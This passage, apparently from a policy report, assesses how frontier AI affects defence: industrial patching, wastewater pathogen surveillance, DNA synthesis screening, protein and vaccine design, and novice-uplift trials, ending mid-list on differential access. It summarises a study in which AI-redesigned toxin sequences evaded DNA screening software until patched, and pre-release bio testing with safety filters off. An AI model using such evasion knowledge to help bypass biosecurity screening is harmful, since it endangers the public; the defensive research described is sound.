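TXOne Networks, which sells industrial security products, surveyed 150 executives in 2024. Most of their organisations patched industrial systems quarterly or less often, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*. In a later survey, TXOne's *From Visibility to Action*, 90% said they applied patches frequently, but the company put patch coverage at only 24%.

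On a quarterly schedule, a patch that becomes ready at a random point in the quarter waits six or seven weeks on average and never more than three months, which is within the head start. But that wait is far longer than the day or two it can take a model to turn the published patch into an exploit. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year would install only about 54% of patches within 6.5 months, even if every patch were ready as soon as somebody found the flaw.

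Some equipment has no patch available. The industrial security company Dragos found that 25% of the advisories it examined in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. In *Launched*, however, Dragos judged that only 3% of industrial vulnerabilities needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protection, such as cutting a controller off from outside networks, and 27% were not worth fixing. Dragos made that assessment when writing an exploit for obscure equipment still took a specialist, so the 3% could rise if exploits become easier to write.

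Attackers also have to reach the equipment. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that they often enter through internet-facing gateways and remote-access devices close to the production network. Some groups specialise in breaking into such devices and then pass the access to others who understand industrial processes, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. This division of labour cuts the time from break-in to disruption from weeks to days. A short head start can help defenders most at these entry points. A water company may need years to replace its controllers, but it can patch a gateway in days, which protects every old machine behind it.

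Patching a gateway does not remove an intruder who has already come through it. In 2025, state-aligned groups copied configuration and alarm files from industrial networks, which could help them interfere with the machinery later. In Mandiant's investigations of espionage and of North Korean IT workers, the intruders had gone unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and those using the BRICKSTORM backdoor for nearly 400. A power company that fixed every known flaw during its head start could still have such an intruder in its network, and would have to find and remove them separately.

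## Can frontier AI help governments detect a pandemic earlier?

Frontier models already help look for outbreaks. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity non-profit, reports that the models have cut the human work of checking suspicious genetic sequences from sewage by about 80%. This frees its experts for other work, but SecureBio does not say how many days sooner it can raise an alarm. Much of the delay comes from collecting and sequencing samples before the analysis, or from deciding how to respond afterwards. Models may help more by making it practical to sequence more samples.

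### Where warnings come from

Most outbreak warnings start when a patient feels ill enough to see a doctor. The doctor orders a test, and the laboratory reports a positive result to the local health department. Officials then look for more cases before they warn the public. New diseases can escape this system because laboratories mostly test for known ones. They often use PCR, which copies one chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to measure. According to SecureBio's *Metagenomics*, a new strain of mpox started an outbreak in September 2023, but nobody identified it until January 2024. The strain lacked the piece of DNA that an existing PCR test looked for. Researchers published the first validated PCR test for it in August 2024, eleven months after the outbreak began.

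Software can also search news reports and online posts for signs of unusual illness, which analysts then check with local officials. HealthMap, a system much older than today's chatbots, picked up early cases of Covid-19 in China as a "cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown etiology", according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). An alert like that doesn't identify the cause, so somebody still has to take samples from patients and find the virus.

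Wastewater testing can detect a virus even when no infected person has seen a doctor. Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, a treatment plant collects a sample, and a laboratory tests it and uploads the result for health officials to compare with hospital data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national system that grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population in 2020 to more than 1,800 sites covering about 45% in 2024 (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*). The system mostly uses PCR, which detects only the pathogens each test is designed to find.

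Metagenomic sequencing doesn't need such a list. The sequencing machine turns a sample into "reads", short stretches of genetic code. Software compares the reads with known genomes and flags any that look dangerous or engineered. An expert reviews the flags, and the team reports any credible one to a health department, which may order a PCR test to confirm it. Detection is difficult because sewage contains little genetic material from human viruses. *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they account for roughly one in 10,000 sequences from CASPER, a US network of SecureBio and partner laboratories.

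Air travellers can carry a virus between continents within days, so the CDC also samples waste from aircraft. Airports often pass waste from many flights through a single machine before it enters the sewer, so one sampling device there can cover a large share of a day's arrivals. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* explains that some respiratory viruses leave very few traces in sewage, so SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston. It had more than 16,000 by March 2026.

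### How much is an earlier warning worth?

Suppose infections double every D days. If N₀ people have the virus at the start, then t days later the number is N₀ × 2^(t/D). A detection system that needs N infections before it can raise an alarm will therefore do so after D × log₂(N/N₀) days. A better system that needs only one k-th as many infections raises the alarm earlier by:

D × log₂(k) days

If infections double every 4 days and the new system is 10 times as sensitive, it detects the outbreak about 13 days earlier, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. Officials then start with a tenth as many infections. For a slower virus that doubles every 10 days, the same improvement gains 33 days. The formula assumes steady growth, so it is unreliable for the first few cases, when whether an outbreak takes off depends on chance.

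Faster processing also reduces the number of infections at the time of the alarm. If infections double every D days, saving s days divides that number by 2^(s/D). With a 4-day doubling time, saving two days means 29% fewer infections, and saving four days halves them.

### Where the days go

CASPER's fastest result up to March 2026 took seven days. It found measles in a sample from 9 March, and a partner notified the local health authority on 16 March. The table's split of those seven days between the steps is illustrative. The table also adds the average wait for the next weekly sample, and a week for officials to confirm the finding and decide what to do.

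| Step | Days now | Days with instant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next weekly sample | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ship and prepare the sample | 2 | 2 |
| Sequence it | 2 | 2 |
| Analyse and review the reads | 2 | 0 |
| Notify the health department | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm the finding and decide | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 17.5 | 15.5 |

A perfect model for analysis would save two of the 17.5 days. Daily sampling would save three, because the average wait would fall to half a day. If officials agreed in advance how to respond to each kind of finding, they might decide in two days instead of seven, which would save five days and leave 58% fewer infections. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, similarly calls for setting clear triggers for action on threats from AI before a crisis.

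The CDC's records show similar delays in a real system. In 2023 and 2024, the median time from collecting a wastewater sample to uploading the result was seven days, half what it had been in 2022. Laboratories tested the samples within two or three days, and the results took about another four days to reach the CDC. Most health departments uploaded their data by hand, and only ten had automated the process by the end of 2024. The CDC asked for data once a week, by Wednesday night, and analysed them on Thursday. Ordinary software and a daily schedule could remove much of that delay without a frontier model.

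### What sensitive detection costs

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much sequencing is needed to find a new virus while it is still rare. They combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses, and used the results to predict how much of a virus's genetic material would appear in sewage at a given level of infection. They then calculated the cost of sequencing enough to collect 100 reads from the virus.

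The table shows their estimates for one site over one year. The columns give the share of local people who have caught the virus by the time it is detected, and each range covers the different studies.

| Type of virus and method | 1% infected | 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like the Covid-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million–over $1 billion |
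| Like the Covid-19 virus, enriched | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. The ranges are very wide, probably because sewers and laboratory methods differ, so no single figure is a reliable basis for a national budget. Enrichment, the cheapest method, uses molecular probes to pull out viruses on a prepared list, here about 40 respiratory viruses. It makes those viruses much cheaper to detect but may make it harder to find an unexpected virus, which is the threat that worries governments most.

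With a 4-day doubling time, detecting a virus at 0.01% instead of 1% gains about 27 days. Based on the most favourable study of untargeted sequencing, this earlier detection would raise a site's yearly cost almost fourteenfold. These cost estimates include only laboratory processing and sequencing, so they would not fall even if AI made the analysis free.

Better samples can reduce the cost of sequencing. McLaren, working with the CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity, found that human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in pooled aircraft waste as in Boston's municipal sewage. If one person in 1,000 had Covid-19, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $75 with aircraft waste, compared with $1,000 with city sewage. The result comes from only four days of samples at one airport. An aircraft sample also covers far fewer people than a sample from a large treatment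 plant, so it may miss a rare infection.

The link between a sewage reading and the number of sick people is also uncertain. Brown University lists this among the unresolved questions that make officials less confident in wastewater data.

### What have national programmes detected?

The CDC's system made some of the first US detections of the Omicron variant in 2021. In 2023 it found the BA.2.86 variant in several states within weeks of its first identification. In those cases scientists were already looking for the Covid-19 virus and knew its genome. The system can also add a new target quickly. When H5N1 bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for H5 viruses rose from 25 to 551. But H5N1 was already known, and the CDC's PCR tests could not have discovered an unknown pathogen.

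Metagenomic projects have found known diseases before doctors did. The Lungfish project, which sequences wastewater and air samples, detected measles in two states in 2025 before either had reported a case, according to Lungfish (2026). CASPER's first measles detection came from a single case in an area with more than a million people, and by March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio cautions that it cannot work out the network's sensitivity without knowing how many cases were missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new virus, because software can match even a few reads to a known genome.

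The wastewater company Biobot tried a larger version during the 2026 World Cup. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that Biobot sequenced 579 samples over ten weeks from 14 sites serving roughly 14 million people, using probes for more than 3,000 viruses. It found 133 viral species relevant to human health and no Ebola or similar virus. In Houston, the amount of Covid-19 virus in sewage closely tracked visits to emergency departments. Biobot reported concerning detections to its partners in under 12 hours on average, though that appears to exclude the time needed to collect and sequence the sample.

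Biobot's most alarming finding was rubella at one site. The amount stayed flat from week to week, whereas it would normally rise or fall if an infection were spreading, and the genetic sequence matched a vaccine strain. The likely source was a local facility that made rubella products. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a similar case at CASPER, whose software flagged a genetically engineered virus that came from vaccine development at one of its sites. In both cases the virus was in the sewage but did not threaten anyone.

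Harmless findings like these could become a serious problem in a large network. Suppose 100 sites each send one sample a week, and one sample in 1,000 contains something alarming but harmless. Officials would get about five such alarms a year. If a real threat appeared once a decade, they would get roughly 50 harmless alarms for each real one. They would need a reliable second test before closing an airport or a school. Biobot had no validated wastewater PCR test for rubella, so it could not check its finding in the way it wanted.

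Britain is at an earlier stage. *Sewage detectives* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), describes PRISM, a programme that uses the country's polio-monitoring network to test sewage from around 25 million people in England. For now it detects whether viruses such as flu, norovirus and Covid-19 are present, but doesn't track how their levels change. UKHSA is also trying untargeted sequencing, and will check how reliable its new methods are before using the data more widely. The next phase, which has £3 million from a national-security fund, will add targets such as measles, bird flu and Lassa fever, and explore sampling at transport hubs.

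*NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), from the Nucleic Acid Observatory (now SecureBio's detection team), reports weekly sequencing of samples from US military facilities under a contract with PHC Global. It mentions no outbreaks at the facilities, so it shows only that such monitoring is feasible.

### Specialised tools and general models

Much of the AI in disease detection consists of specialised tools that an agency can use without access to a frontier model. HealthMap sorts news and online reports, and other models identify known pathogens from their genomes or predict where an outbreak will spread. Some combine genetic data with case records to reconstruct how a virus reached a region. The National Academies' committee thought real-time biosurveillance with AI was "within reach", but warned that predicting how dangerous an unfamiliar organism might be would take larger and better datasets.

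SecureBio's review system is the clearest example of a general model being useful for pandemic detection. Ordinary software still searches the billions of sequencing reads and flags a small fraction, but as sequencing grew, even that fraction threatened to overwhelm the human reviewers. SecureBio now gives frontier models the flagged reads, notes on what each read appears to match, written criteria, and access to BLAST, a standard tool for comparing a sequence with public databases. The models handle the clear-cut cases, and people review the rest.

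The 80% reduction measures workload, not accuracy. SecureBio's update does not report how often the models dismissed flags that mattered, or whether a cheaper model would have done as well on the same flags. We therefore don't know how much frontier AI improves detection. A simple test would be to mix sequences from dangerous viruses into ordinary data without telling the reviewers, then compare how many the people, an older model and a frontier model each catch.

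General models also seem well suited to reading outbreak reports in many languages, but they are hard to test fairly on past epidemics. A model trained on thousands of articles about Covid-19 will easily recognise its first signs in a report from December 2019. Forecasting tests have the same problem, since the training data may include the epidemic's outcome. A fair test would use outbreaks that began after the model's training data ended, and would count false alarms as well as successes. It would also need to compare the model with a specialised system such as HealthMap, which a government could use instead.

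### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026. OpenAI sponsored outside developers and extended access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected US government and allied partners for public health and biodefence. Its proposed uses for governments included early-warning systems and outbreak planning.

Most of the partner projects OpenAI described at launch had aims other than detecting a pandemic earlier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was examining how AI could help design and evaluate treatments. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model in protein engineering, partly to characterise new biological threats. Fourth Eon Biosecurity planned to test it for screening DNA orders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development,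 got access for work that included a vaccine against the Ebola outbreak in central Africa. The World Health Organization had declared that outbreak an emergency on 17 May, R&D World notes, so the model came too late to help detect it.

Livermore may be the partner best placed to test GPT-Rosalind on detection, because one of its centres also belongs to CASPER. It could give the model the same flagged reads that SecureBio gives to other frontier models and compare the results.

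In its June action plan, OpenAI listed metagenomic sequencing, sorting suspicious sequences, and combining clinical and environmental data as "potential applications". It promised to measure AI's effects on biological defence and to publish high-level findings where safe. It also called for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress", which is a sensible standard for judging the programme.

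OpenAI does not appear to have published any such measurement for outbreak detection by early December. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, evaluates a newer model's useful abilities in medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied life-science research. Skill in genomics could help with analysing sewage, but a high score would not show that a health department had learned of an outbreak sooner. Six months is also a short time to demonstrate earlier detection, particularly when serious outbreaks are rare.

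### Are samples, money and decisions the real shortage?

Even if everything SecureBio reports is correct, a sceptic could argue that AI distracts from the need to sample more sewage, since better software doesn't help towns where nobody collects samples. The CDC's wastewater network covered less than half the US population in 2024, and its number of sites had fallen slightly since 2023. CASPER could monitor for entirely new viruses, but it depends heavily on philanthropic money.

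The response is another weak point. Matus and Harrison write that they had most underestimated the work of notifying health departments and helping them respond. Officials asked Biobot how far they should trust a faint signal and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and considers how to build, finance and govern a better system. OpenAI acknowledges in its own plan that progress in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public-health operations.

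AI could bring detection forward more by allowing more sampling than by speeding up analysis. If models do 80% of the review, the same experts can handle five times as many flags, and so roughly five times as much sequencing. A network could then detect a virus at about a fifth of the previous level of infection. If infections double every four days, that gains about nine days, compared with the two days saved by instant analysis in the timeline above.

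The extra sequencing would cost a modest amount by the standards of national security. CASPER typically collects about a billion pairs of reads from each sample, or roughly 300 billion bases of genetic code. At the Nucleic Acid Observatory's price of about $3 per billion bases, sequencing one sample costs around $900. Sequencing five times as much every week would add nearly $190,000 a year for each site, or about $19 million for a network of 100 sites, excluding the cost of collecting and preparing the samples. Officials would get the full gain only if they acted as soon as they received the warning, and they would lose all of it if they waited nine days for confirmation.

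## Does AI also speed up DNA screening, vaccines and drugs?

Detecting outbreaks is only one part of biological defence. Companies that make DNA screen orders to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it, and vaccines and drugs limit the harm after a release. AI tools have exposed a weakness in the screening, which software developers then largely repaired, and have made it easier to design new proteins. They have done much less for trials, factories and clinics, which account for most of the time it takes to get a vaccine or drug to patients.

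### How a DNA maker checks an order

A scientist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before the company makes anything, its software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Cells read DNA as instructions for making proteins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. A close match goes to further review.

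The company also checks who is ordering, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated research makes sense. An order for a toxin gene may be routine from a vaccine laboratory but alarming from a private address.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best place to interrupt a biological attack, because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that attackers can't tell which ones don't. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

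Real attackers have hardly tested these checks. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience said in 2025 that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. That is reassuring, but it means most of the evidence on screening comes from simulated attacks.

### The weakness that AI exposed

The largest such simulation is Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, and the team tested whether the software would still recognise the result.

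Researchers used open-source tools to produce about 76,000 digital designs based on 72 harmful proteins, and ran them through DNA screening software. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story in *Science*, reports that the worst tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The developers then patched their software. An earlier version of the researchers' paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the patches.

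Reading these two figures as a before and after overstates the improvement. The 75% describes one tool, while the 97% is an average across tools and covers only designs that computer measures rated more likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. A later laboratory study, using harmless proteins, suggested that design tools were not yet good enough to disguise a protein from the patched software while keeping it working.

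The repair followed the rules of coordinated disclosure for software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team consulted the company's security staff, borrowed a protocol from computer emergency response teams and decided whom it could safely tell. The team published only after the developers had upgraded their software.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the patched software could recognise the same designs in short fragments. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better. A company that gets too many false alarms might be tempted to make its software less sensitive.

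The protection may not last, because the team expects software that looks for resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts the same for official lists of dangerous agents. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins, the easiest case. No such tool was ready for use in July 2026.

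Governments did not need to run a frontier model for any of this. Specialised open-source tools produced the designs, and the companies' own developers wrote the patches. A general model may be more useful for checking customers, because that involves a lot of reading about people and institutions. Researchers have begun to test this.

### Which screening rules are binding?

The main US rule on DNA screening applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for life-science research. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these recipients will have to use certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It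 must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A buyer who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to monitor their own purchases.

The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that they can bypass the checks a supplier would make, and recommends building tamper-resistant screening into them. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

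The rule does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them, and NTI wants Congress to combine the bills to cover every supplier. For now, a supplier with only private customers can save money by not screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王's Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage, reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder and hoped suppliers would start screening all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that people can alter existing DNA instead of ordering it from scratch, so screening synthesis orders is a less complete barrier than IFP suggests. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

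Britain's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission proposed mandatory rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

### How far is a protein design from a drug?

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without using a specialised biology model. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presents evidence that, for five target molecules, some of the new proteins attached to the target they were designed for.

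A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 small proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that 18 of the 35 bound one target, IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA. The models did better at redesigning the binding parts of existing antibodies, where 70% of 182 designs bound.

A success rate of 11% is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates together and needs only a few that work. But the general model did not achieve this rate alone, because specialised software helped choose which candidates to test. On one benchmark for designing a protein with a given fold, OpenAI's model had a success rate of 18.9%, compared with 17.1% for the specialised model Proteina, so a laboratory that already had Proteina would gain little for that task.

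The targets were also human proteins involved in processes such as inflammation and cancer, not proteins from a pathogen. To treat an infection, a protein would normally have to attach to a part of the virus that the virus needs and stop that part from working. It must also avoid sticking to healthy tissue, survive in the body long enough to help, and not provoke a dangerous immune reaction. Manufacturers must then be able to make it in quantity. Showing that a protein binds to its target does not show that it meets any of these requirements, and only candidates that pass further laboratory and animal tests go on to trials in people.

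### A vaccine within 100 days

CEPI, the international vaccine funder, wants a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of scientists identifying a new pandemic threat. It set this target in 2021, and the G7 governments endorsed it. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to its first US authorisation.

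| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Choose the design | 2 |
| Make the first batch for trials | 25 |
| Test the batch and start the first trial | 38 |
| Run early trials and prepare the large one | 133 |
| Run the large trial and get authorisation | 144 |
| Total | 342 |

AI has made the clearest difference in design, but Moderna spent only two of its 342 days on that stage. Even an instant design would have left the company 240 days over the 100-day target. Moderna could choose its design so quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Design might take months for an unfamiliar virus, and AI could save far more time there.

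A model can rule out weak candidates so that scientists test fewer of them in the laboratory, but it can't make cells grow or animals respond faster. Trials also take time. Volunteers need weeks to develop immunity, and Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people had to continue until enough of them had caught Covid-19 to show whether the vaccine worked. AI might shorten the wait for infections by helping to choose trial sites where the disease is spreading.

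OpenAI's protein results don't concern the later stages of approval, manufacturing and delivery. A model can help a company assemble its application for approval and help a regulator read it, but the regulator still needs the trial results. Manufacturing went faster during Covid-19 mainly because governments paid companies to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Delivery then required refrigerated transport, staff, and people willing to be vaccinated.

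CEPI's plan relies mostly on work done before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready. AI can help with the prototypes. If infections kept doubling every four days, one would become about 33 million in 100 days, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would depend on other measures to slow the spread.

### Why biology differs from software

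Mozilla can update millions of browsers remotely, but even a perfectly designed vaccine protects nobody until doses are made, delivered to clinics and given to people who agree to have them.

Failures in biosecurity also do more harm than failures in cyber defence. An intruder who breaks into one hospital's network generally has to find a way into the next, although some malware spreads by itself. A contagious virus spreads through human contact, and the deaths it causes, unlike the loss of backed-up data, cannot be reversed. One successful release can therefore outweigh many failed attempts. This supports Scharfman and Strahle's argument that AI will speed up attackers more than the physical work of defence.

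But physical work slows attackers too. A model can write a cyber exploit and run it within the same system. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that somebody planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, use equipment and make the procedure work in a laboratory. Each step gives defenders a chance to stop the attacker. DNA screening is especially useful because it is the part of biological defence most like software. A developer can update it centrally, and the new version protects everybody downstream of the suppliers that install it.

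### Do models help novices plan attacks?

AI models do well on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and that it could carry out protein-design tasks and reproduce published biology software. Scores on SecureBio's index of such tests have risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower because they refuse more requests.

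These scores measure the model's performance, not its user's. A reader of SecureBio's article asked how a higher score could prove that a non-expert would be more dangerous in a real laboratory. The best way to find out is to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare what they can do. The published trials have had mixed results.

In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, small teams spent seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

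A 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on most of the tests that had an expert baseline. This suggests that models can now make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested practical skill by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that used the internet without AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its chance of success at about 1.4 times the other group's, but the uncertainty range included no benefit. About nine people completed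 the core sequence, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

The evidence that models help novices is therefore much stronger for knowledge than for laboratory work. This is somewhat reassuring, since an attacker needs both. But the participants in Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models are considerably better at troubleshooting. A trained biologist might also gain more than a novice from the same advice. The trial therefore gives governments only a weak reason to delay defences that take years to build.

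### What would defenders do with a head start?

SecureBio wants governments to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model becomes as significant for biological attacks as Claude Mythos was for cyberattacks. It calls Anthropic's early release of Mythos to defenders "an ad hoc success" that depended on one company's choice. But after Anthropic later released Claude Fable, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide.

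The proposal would give independent evaluators proper access to frontier models and legally protect developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. It would standardise tests so that results can be compared between models. It would also require users, by default, to verify their identity before getting advanced biological capabilities. SecureBio tests models itself, so it could gain work from the first two measures, but it is hard to see how a government could respond sensibly to a dangerous model without some such tests.

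The proposal does not explain what defenders would do with the time they gained. The closest equivalent to patching software would be to let the developers of DNA-screening software test it against the new model and fix any weaknesses. In cyber, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about six months. If biology followed the same pattern, the developers would have to work faster than the *Science* team, which took about two years to go from first idea to publication. However, the patches were ready before publication, and a team with an established procedure could move more quickly.

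Some other preparations would fit into six months. Health departments could add new targets to wastewater tests, as they did for bird flu in 2024. Regulators and vaccine companies could agree on trial designs, and hospitals could check their stocks of masks. But a government could not build a vaccine factory or take a new drug through trials in that time. Even the new US screening rule would not be fully in force if a six-month head start began in December 2026.

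It is also unclear when the head start would begin. SecureBio expects biological danger to increase gradually, with no single clear threshold, so officials could spend much of the available time arguing about whether a model was dangerous enough to act on. Governments can start on factories, stockpiles and trial networks without waiting for a model to fail a test, and these would also help against a natural pandemic. Early access to the model is most valuable to the few specialists who could use it immediately, such as those who maintain the screening software.

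## Do these gains need broad national-security deployment or only narrow access?

Most of the defensive work that AI has improved requires only a few specialist teams to have access, and none of it requires a frontier model in every military and intelligence office. Some teams do need a model on a classified network, a separate computer system where a government keeps its secrets. The better reasons for broad deployment concern how staff learn to use AI, who pays for secure computers, and whether a company may limit what a government does with its product. These reasons have little to do with patching software or controlling outbreaks.

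### What each task needs

The table compares nine tasks. A less restricted model is one that refuses fewer requests, for example when a tester asks for an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The last column gives the narrowest access that would probably be enough for each task, judging by how people have done the work so far or, if the work is secret, by what it involves.

| Task | Who does it | Data it needs | Less restricted model? | Classified network? | Smallest grant that suffices |
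|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | Software companies, maintainers, security firms | Public source code | Sometimes, to prove a flaw | No | Access for those groups, none for agencies |
| Scanning civilian government code | CISA and the agencies that own the code | Unpublished source code | Sometimes, to prove a flaw | No | One CISA team and each agency's programmers, for listed code |
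| Scanning classified systems | The NSA and the systems' operators | Secret code and network plans | Yes | Yes | One cleared testing team, for listed systems |
| Incident response | The victim, its contractors and CISA | Logs and samples of malware | Yes | Only if the attack hit one | Responders approved in advance, or an open-weight model |
| Attribution from secret intelligence | Intelligence analysts | Intercepted messages, data from foreign networks | Sometimes, to study malware | Yes | The analysts who track hackers, for searching and summarising |
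| Outbreak analysis | Laboratories and health departments | Genetic sequences and case reports | Rarely | No | The experts who review suspicious sequences |
| DNA screening | DNA makers and developers of screening software | Orders and lists of dangerous sequences | Yes, to test the software | No | Early access for the developers |
| Countermeasure design | Drug companies and public laboratories | Protein structures and test results | Sometimes | Rarely | Named research projects |
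| Disrupting attackers on their own networks | Cyber Command, the NSA and police | Intelligence on attackers' servers | Yes | Usually | Separate approval for each operation |

Only three of the nine tasks normally need a classified network: scanning classified systems, attributing attacks using secret intelligence, and disrupting attackers. For the other six, most of the people who need access work for companies, laboratories and civilian agencies.

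Public code is the clearest case of a gain that doesn't need broad national-security deployment. OpenAI's *Daybreak* web page gives results for Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check what the models find in 65 open-source projects and test each patch before a maintainer sees it. The project relied on security firms and maintainers, and no government agency had to run a model for it. It identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted patches equal 24% of the issues, about twice the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that have a known patch. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI worked with far fewer projects and does not say how severe the issues were.

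An agency has a stronger case for access to a model when it owns the software being checked. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, give the example of government off-the-shelf software, which the government owns and reuses across its agencies. Project Glasswing does not cover these programs, and only the government can find and fix their flaws. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want CISA to choose suitable tools, including the open-source systems from DARPA's competition, and the White House budget office to direct agencies to use them. Only the programmers who maintain each program would need access.

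For incident response, getting approval early matters more than having many users, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused its requests. Analysts who trace foreign hackers through intercepted messages need a model on the network that holds those messages, but they are only a small part of an intelligence agency.

### How narrow access works

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a framework called differential access. The idea is to shape who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches:

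- **Promote Access** applies to lower-risk abilities, which developers make widely available and encourage defenders to adopt.
- **Manage Access** applies to medium-risk abilities, which developers distribute under controls, with some defenders getting priority.
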